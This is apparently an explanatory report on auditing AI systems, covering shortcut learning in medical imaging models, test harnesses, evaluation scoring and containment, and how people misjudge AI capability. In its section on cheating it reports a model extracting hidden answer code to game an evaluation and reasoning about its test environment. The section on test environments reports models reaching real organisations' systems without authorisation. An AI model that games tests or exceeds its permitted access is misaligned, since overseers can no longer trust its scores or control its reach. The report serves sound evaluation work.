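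To remove this shortcut, the team cropped away the edges of the images, where the markers usually are, and retrained the models, but the results at other hospitals were no better. They suspect the models switched to other shortcuts, such as how the patient was positioned. Better data helped more. A model trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and the same period scored 0.80 on outside images instead of 0.70, with about a twentieth as many training images as the Spanish dataset.

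These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Testing by subgroup and at outside sites

An auditor can look for shortcuts by breaking up the test results:

1. List features that might predict the answer without being evidence for it, such as treatment devices, scanner type, text on the image and the patient's age.
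2. Label these features in the test cases. Include cases where the feature and the disease come apart, such as a collapsed lung without a drain and a drain without a collapsed lung.
3. Calculate the rates of missed cases and false alarms for each combination, and report how many cases each rate rests on.
4. Repeat the test at hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data.

The list is the weak point, because nobody can label a feature they haven't thought of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also looked for such features by starting from the model's errors. They discovered the drains by having a radiologist review the mistakes, but this method depends on the radiologist spotting a pattern and can miss rare types of case. They also had software group the X-rays by the model's internal representation of them and looked for groups with many errors. Only 17% of the collapsed lungs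 in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so this would have pointed an auditor towards the drains. The same method did not separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason why grouping cases by a network's internal representation may not reveal the cause of its errors. Training pushes the network to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so the representation may not contain the property causing the errors. Sorting cases by hospital records doesn't help either if the records don't mention that property.

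Subgroups also tend to be small. The same team found that a model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which doctors are most likely to want help with. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. A safety case that relies on a subgroup result needs enough examples in that subgroup to support it.

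Comparisons between groups can also make a model look biased when it isn't. If one group of patients has more of the hard diagnoses, a model will do worse on that group even if its accuracy on each diagnosis is the same for every group. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for this by sampling the same mix of diagnoses, and of positive and negative cases, for every demographic group.

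Testing at outside hospitals catches shortcuts that nobody listed, but only if they stop working there. In both of the COVID-19 datasets, a higher proportion of men than women were positive, and the researchers showed that their networks could learn to tell a patient's sex from the X-ray, even at new hospitals. Some of the remaining 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease, although they inferred this rather than measuring it directly.

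Auditors can also test the data before anyone trains a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes detectors that each look for one kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a model could learn the same shortcut. The paper reports that sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had put together. A clean result rules out only the shortcuts that the detectors look for.

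### Why heat maps can reassure wrongly

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Developers often present a few heat maps as evidence that a model uses the right information. For example, *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans using a two-stage time-distributed capsule network* (2022) shows heat maps of three CT slices and states that the model attends to relevant locations.

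DeGrave found that several of the COVID-19 X-ray studies had published only one to three heat maps each and reported no shortcuts, even though their training data had the flaw described above. When his team looked at more images, the heat maps frequently highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm.

A larger sample would still only show which part of the X-ray influenced the model. A chest drain lies inside the chest, so a bright patch there on the heat map could reflect the collapsed lung, the tube or both. Other shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or the image's sharpness and contrast, affect the whole X-ray. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19 in Chest X-ray Images* (2021), Bassi and Attux found signs of bias from their database even though their model's heat maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important. A bright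 patch on a side marker is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the model may still be using a shortcut when the patch is on the lung.

### Changing the picture to find the reason

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a real one that makes the model change its answer. By comparing versions, people can see what kind of feature affects the answer as well as where it is. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images to audit five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps.

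1. The researchers trained a generative model (one that produces images) to alter skin photographs so that a given classifier would rate them as more benign or more malignant. The altered photographs had to look realistic and stay close to the original.
2. For each photograph, they produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version. They discarded pairs that did not get the intended answers from the classifier or had visible flaws.
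3. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They noted which one looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction it moved the classifier.
5. They then changed one of these features, the colour tint, directly in 20,260 real images to confirm that it had the predicted effect.

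The results were partly reassuring because the most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use. All but one of the classifiers consistently treated darker lesions as more suspicious. The exception did so on ordinary photographs but not on images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), because its training had included no such images.

The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and pinkness. A pinker image made the classifier DeepDerm more likely to label a lesion benign and the app Scanoma more likely to label it malignant. Lighting and camera settings can produce the same tint, so two photographs of the same mole could get different results. A heat map would probably not have revealed this, because the tint covers the whole picture.

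In many pairs, the "malignant" version had darker background skin. The method could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin colour or to poor lighting, because the generative model can change several related features at once. DeGrave and colleagues find both possibilities worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

This audit can uncover features that nobody thought to list, but the dermatologists must be able to see and describe them. It reveals little about features that rarely occur in the images. How often a feature appears also doesn't measure how strongly it affects the answer. The audit took two specialists, thousands of images and full access to each model, which some other developers refused to give. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) have since applied counterfactual images to models that analyze tissue slides, in *Counterfactual Diffusion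 Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*.

DeGrave describes an experiment in which investigators ran a skin cancer system on the same lesions before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a purple ink surgeons use. The ink affected the answers, even though the system was already approved for sale in Europe.

### Mapping failures before testing

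Somebody has to decide which errors matter for each of these tests. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do this in *The medical algorithmic audit*. The auditor begins with the clinical task and maps the errors the system could make in it before choosing tests. The tests include exploratory analysis of actual errors, subgroup testing and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the system fail). The auditor then puts measures in place to limit the harm from the weaknesses found.

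For the collapsed-lung detector, such a map might look like this:

| Possible failure | Consequence | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses collapsed lungs without drains | An untreated patient waits | Use only X-rays taken before treatment | Don't let a negative result lower a patient's priority |
| Reports a collapse because a drain is present | Staff investigate a lung that has recovered | Use X-rays with drains but no collapse | Exclude patients with drains |
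| Responds to the hospital's text markers | Accuracy falls at another hospital | Swap the markers, then test at an outside site | Test locally before use |

This order of work would have exposed the problem with the 0.87 early on. An auditor who first asks which patients the detector is supposed to help will notice that most of the positive test cases come from patients doctors have already treated. A map made in advance still contains only the failures that the people who drew it up can imagine, so they need the exploratory analysis to find others. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share responsibility for auditing and to exchange feedback once the system is in use, because some failures will appear only then.

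Researchers have carried out at least one such audit before clinical use. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), an editorial in The Lancet Digital Health, describes how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector and found, among other barriers to its use, that it detected fewer fractures at the preset alarm threshold. AUC can hide this failure because it measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the threshold. It is unclear how many developers or hospitals now carry out a comparable audit before deployment. DeGrave wrote in 2024 that hundreds of medical AI systems had approval in the United States, but that researchers had made little use of the available tools for explaining how image models reach their answers.

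### Whether newer models still take shortcuts

The drain and COVID-19 studies examined small, specialised networks that predate today's large models, which read images and text together. The newer models may still have the same problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning affects many types of model and that adding training data does not always reduce it. The text-only model that beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark in Asadi's study also used a shortcut, but found it in the wording of the questions.

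For large models that do receive the X-ray, the evidence is less direct. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tested general-purpose and medical models and found that good average accuracy could hide a sharp drop in performance on particular diagnoses. The main result held on images in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung, so bad labels are unlikely to explain it. An overall score can therefore still mislead an assessor, as it did in 2019, but the study doesn't show which features the models use instead of the right ones. An auditor can't assume that a newer model is free of shortcuts, or that it has the same ones as its predecessors.

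### When a shortcut does no harm

Someone might reasonably object that patients care about correct answers, not how a model reaches them. Doctors also use indirect clues, and DeGrave himself said that inferring a higher risk from old age is "not wrong per se". If a shortcut predicts the disease equally well wherever people use the system, the model will stay accurate.

But the shortcut has to work for the patients whose care depends on the answer. Suppose a detector finds 95% of collapsed lungs with drains and 50% of those without, and let d be the share of collapsed lungs that have drains:

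share detected = d × 95% + (1 − d) × 50%

In an illustrative example, a detector finds 86% of collapsed lungs on a ward where 80% of patients have drains, but only 50% in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet. The same model can pass a test in one part of a hospital and fail badly in another.

A stable shortcut can also mislead a doctor who doesn't know about it. Suppose being elderly doubles the odds of an infection, and the model's answer reflects only the patient's age. A doctor who has already accounted for age and then treats the model's answer as new evidence from the X-ray will double the odds twice. The combined judgement would be wrong even if the model were as accurate as its developer claimed. Measuring the catch rate would show whether doctors notice.

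A shortcut is therefore harmless only if its link with the disease stays the same once the system is in use, it works for the patients who need the answer, and the people using the result know what it adds to their own information. A new scanner, a different hospital or a change in when doctors insert drains can suddenly change the link. Software that flags unusual images may give no warning. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that subtle differences in how staff take an image can reduce accuracy without making the image look unusual enough to trigger an alarm. If developers knowingly accept a shortcut, the safety case should name it and list the changes that require a new test.

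## Systems that can do more than their assessors assume

Tests can miss things that a system is able to do. Assessors then choose safeguards that are too weak, which is a hazard even if the system does its normal job well. For example, a hospital might connect a model to its prescribing software because the model never managed to change a prescription during testing.

### What a failed attempt shows

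Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Assessors choose the wording of the task, the tools the model may use, how long it may run and what counts as success. They also choose the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and carries out its replies. Any of these choices can change the same model's score.

If a model succeeds without guessing or cheating, the assessor knows that it can do the task. If it fails, the assessor knows only that this set-up did not produce the behaviour:

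score with the set-up tested ≤ score with the best possible set-up

A test gives a lower limit on a system's ability, but showing that the system is safe because it can't do something requires an upper limit. Repeating the same test doesn't supply one. If a model fails at a dangerous task in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, and that figure applies only to the set-up tested.

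### One model with two harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, gives an example of what a harness can do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer actions.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry notes forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

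| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the difference is still about 36 percentage points. An auditor who had only the Standard harness could have raised the effort from low to maximum, seen the score rise to 62.7%, and concluded that Astra could do little better.

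OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect too.

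ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. An auditor assessing a finished product usually needs the Provider Adapter result.

To measure how much a new version has improved, though, the auditor has to use the same harness for both versions. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had published this comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

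### When the model cheats

The scoring rules can matter just as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep running.

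METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
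|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, but the result then depends on how well METR detects cheating, and the model gets no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

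Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would score below that threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it otherwise. An auditor should therefore choose the scoring rule before the test and also report the results under the alternative rules. The auditor should report the cheating as a separate finding, because a model that gets around the limits of a test may also get around limits that a safety case relies on.

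Without a robust measurement, METR relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models and did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI classes as critical. This may well be right, but OpenAI, the company under assessment, supplied the benchmark scores.

METR also observed the model reasoning about its test environment. METR warns that if later models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection, and an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out.

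### When the test environment is not isolated

Assessors can also be wrong about what a system can reach. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Everyone involved, including Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had wrongly assumed that the environment was cut off from the internet.

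The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the three organisations. Spot checks would probably have missed these six runs, because a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them.

Anthropic had run these tests without the safeguards it puts on its products because it wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Assessors depend more on that containment as they try harder to bring out a model's full ability.

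In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now follows these practices in its own cybersecurity tests and asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced safeguards to do the same:

- Verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, with no internet access by default.
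- Look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution, because models are more likely to exceed the intended limits when it has none.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the tester is wrong about the connection, whereas a statement that there is no internet becomes false.
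- Monitor runs as they happen, and stop any run that goes outside its limits.

Anthropic later added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since introduced a test in which the environment is faulty and the task has no permitted solution.

Evaluation customers also need to know whether a fault discovered months later affected their results. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the incidents, argues that evaluators should keep a record of each run's configuration. A hospital that relies on an outside test could ask for these records in its contract.

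### Looking beyond the part that was tested

Even a well-run test covers only part of what an organisation operates. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from a partial or simplified view, and describes four ways this happens. Auditors may examine a company's best-known product and miss internal tools with wider permissions. Someone may add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of a system that takes many actions in a row. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but leave the model itself open to theft, and a thief could run it without the safeguards.

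A hospital could make a similar mistake. Suppose it approves a model that summarises patient records, and a later update lets the model send messages to pharmacies. The original test may still be valid for the summaries, but nobody has assessed what the model might do by sending messages.

*Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including all its models and the systems around them, how it uses its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions about safety. Auditors should state the conditions their findings depend on, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with a wider scope than usual, which covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

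### How much auditors can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At AAL-1, which corresponds to current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires them to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

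Most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users at the end of 2025. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that access matters.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was low. For example, a survey about the use of Anthropic's models had problems with its sample size and questions. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached a threshold it had set, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

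In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, METR could not say for certain whether the pace had doubled, even with the access it had.

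Readers outside the company can check much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees can use internal systems and publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

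By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Both kinds of review can be called independent because outsiders wrote them, so a safety case that cites an outside review should state what the reviewers saw and who could stop them from publishing.

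### Whether the strongest test overstates the danger

One objection to full elicitation is that it measures what experts can get out of a model, while ordinary users get much less. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An assessor who looked only at such results might restrict a system because of abilities that no nurse or driver would bring out, and buyers might expect too much of the system in everyday use.

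However, the strongest set-up is sometimes a common one. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and condensed records in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex, so a harness without them can understate what ordinary users get. Astra's better result was also cheaper, at $18,817 for 99.9% compared with $26,098 for 62.7%. When a stronger set-up does take expertise, one person can build it and share it with everyone else.

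The right test set-up depends on the claim the auditor is checking. If a hospital claims that doctors can rely on a system to spot dangerous drug combinations, the auditor should test it with ordinary doctors and the usual settings. If the hospital claims that the system can't change a prescription, the auditor needs the strongest set-up anyone could plausibly assemble, because a single changed prescription would disprove the claim.

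## How people judge what a system can do

An overseer such as a nurse or driver can't run thousands of tests, so they watch the system handle some cases and judge from its successes and failures how it will do on the rest. This works tolerably well with a human colleague, because someone who can do a difficult calculation can normally do an easy one too, but it is much less reliable with AI.

### Generalising from a single answer

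Seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that the model will get another question right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this change with what they call the human generalisation function.

Researchers asked paid volunteers how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. The volunteers then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and covered subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

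In a pilot survey, most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. The resulting 18,972 examples over-represent pairs that change beliefs, so they can't show how often people generalise in everyday use.

The study does show that people generalise in a regular way. When the researchers tested BERT on 492 new question pairs, it predicted whether people's beliefs would change with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right. But people's generalisations can be wrong. In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly identified which position a footballer was playing after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle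 wrong.

More experience may not correct such beliefs. In an experiment described in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

People decide which tasks to give a model, so its success in use depends on their beliefs as well as its ability:

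success rate in use = sum over all kinds of task of (share of the work × success rate on that kind)

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user sees the first model fail at calculus and so gives it only arithmetic, all of which it gets right. If the user then sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and gives it equal amounts of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets only two-thirds right, although it can do more than the first.

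The researchers then checked how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight real models, using BERT to estimate the expectations. They gave wrong answers more weight to represent higher stakes. For example, a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer is treating a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as a right one is good. A higher score means a better match:

| Model | Relies on it when 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
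|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes had minor consequences and the worst when they had very serious ones. The researchers conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence.

The reversal is small. The models' scores in the last column differ by at most 0.013, and they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. It is more worrying that all the scores are low. Those in the last column depend almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and they imply that people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of getting those questions right.

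These models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with current ones. A newer model would answer more of the questions correctly, but people would still have to guess which ones it would get wrong.

### What people find easy and what machines find easy

One likely cause of these wrong guesses is that people expect an AI to struggle with the same things they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this in *Human Learning about AI*, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. A problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

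In one study, 911 paid participants predicted ChatGPT's results and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find hard. The effect was about half as strong for ChatGPT, where there should have been none. People also lowered their expectations more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

In a second experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and learned whether their choice had succeeded. A colour marked each problem as belonging to an easy or a hard set. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. If the sets are equally large, giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI solves 72% overall, compared with 66% for the AI alone and about half for humans alone.

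After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. When the researchers presented the same AI as a nameless "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best split rose from 55% to 73%. Presenting a system as human-like can therefore make people misjudge it. A product's name can also raise expectations.

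The same habit can make people reject a good system. Most answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, were very useful, but Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless ones. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the less understandable kind of mistake, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

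People also expect an AI to choose much as people do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) complicates this with an experiment in which 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

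The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest, but haven't yet tested, that people may accept an odd pattern of failures if they can see it clearly, as they could here. Participants also rated the usefulness of AI in general before and after the experiment, and errors on simple diagrams lowered those ratings slightly more than errors on complex ones did.

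### When assessors expect too much

People who assess a system can make the same kind of assumption. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) simulated safety audits of an AI that detects people near railway tracks. Participants looked at sequences of images in which red highlights marked everyone the AI had supposedly detected, and rated how well it had performed. Müller had created the highlights by hand, without a real AI, so that she could control which people were missed, how visible they were and how many images each mistake affected.

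The 33 participants in the first experiment were told in a video that the system's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge risk, such as whether someone might step onto the tracks. But across the three experiments, people's position relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most.

The participants in that first experiment came from a university's volunteer pool, and professional assessors might be more disciplined. It is also sensible to worry more about a missed person on the tracks than about one on a platform, but a rating that reflects this worry no longer measures how well the system detects people. Two equally good detectors could get different ratings because one was tested on more dangerous scenes. An auditor can avoid this by recording whether the system detected each person and, separately, how dangerous each miss would have been.

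### The calibration gap

Overseers also have to judge individual answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. Software can read this probability, but users normally don't see it.

The 301 participants each judged 40 answers. For each one, they read the question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

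Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A common measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of all answers × |average confidence − share correct|)

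For example, suppose people are 90% confident in each of 60 answers, and 70% of those answers are right. They are 60% confident in each of another 40, and 50% of those are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

A low ECE doesn't prove that people can tell right answers from wrong ones. In this example, where 62 of the 100 answers are right, someone who said "62%" every time would have an ECE of zero even with no idea which answers to check. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also used the AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

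The calibration gap is the difference between how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches their accuracy and how closely the model's own confidence does. People had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the models in all three comparisons, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the model. The models' confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, but people's confidence reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

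The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People would probably overestimate a model less on an ordinary mix of questions.

### Longer explanations and honest wording

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

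Matching the wording to the model's confidence made people's estimates better calibrated and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this match by keeping only the cases in which the model sounded unsure when it was unsure and confident when it was confident.

This remedy works only if the model's confidence is reliable, and the training that turns a language model into a chatbot can make it less so. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after such training. Average ECE rose from about 0.06 to 0.22 once the trained models were used in their normal chat format. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the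 researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a confidence rating reduced the problem without retraining.

The closest recent follow-up that studies people, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), compares different kinds of explanation. School leavers saw eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

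Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether the answers are correct, but their figures only partly support this. People accepted 66% of answers that came with a one-sided argument and 57% of answers without any explanation, but most of the increase was in correct answers. Accepted answers were most likely to be wrong when people saw no explanation.

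Showing people arguments for and against an answer gave the best balance. They judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% when they saw only the answer, and accepted fewer of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The result is a reason to try two-sided explanations in a hospital or control room, but not to assume that they work there.

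### Asking overseers to predict failures

An auditor can test overseers' beliefs about a system by choosing cases with known answers and asking the overseers, before they see the output, how likely the system is to get each one right. The cases should include some that look easy but that the system gets wrong, and some that look hard but that it gets right. Otherwise, overseers can score well by assuming that whatever is hard for them is hard for the system.

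One way to mark the predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system gets 80% of cases right. Someone who knows only this average and always says "80%" scores 0.16, while an overseer who always says "95%" scores 0.18. An overseer who doesn't score below 0.16 has shown no useful knowledge of where the system fails, even after years of working with it.

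Researchers have already tried the basic method. Dreyfuss and Raux paid participants for accurate predictions, and Anthis and colleagues added bids to show whether people would stake money on their beliefs. These experiments used members of the public and simple tasks, so they don't establish how well the method would work in a safety audit of doctors or drivers.

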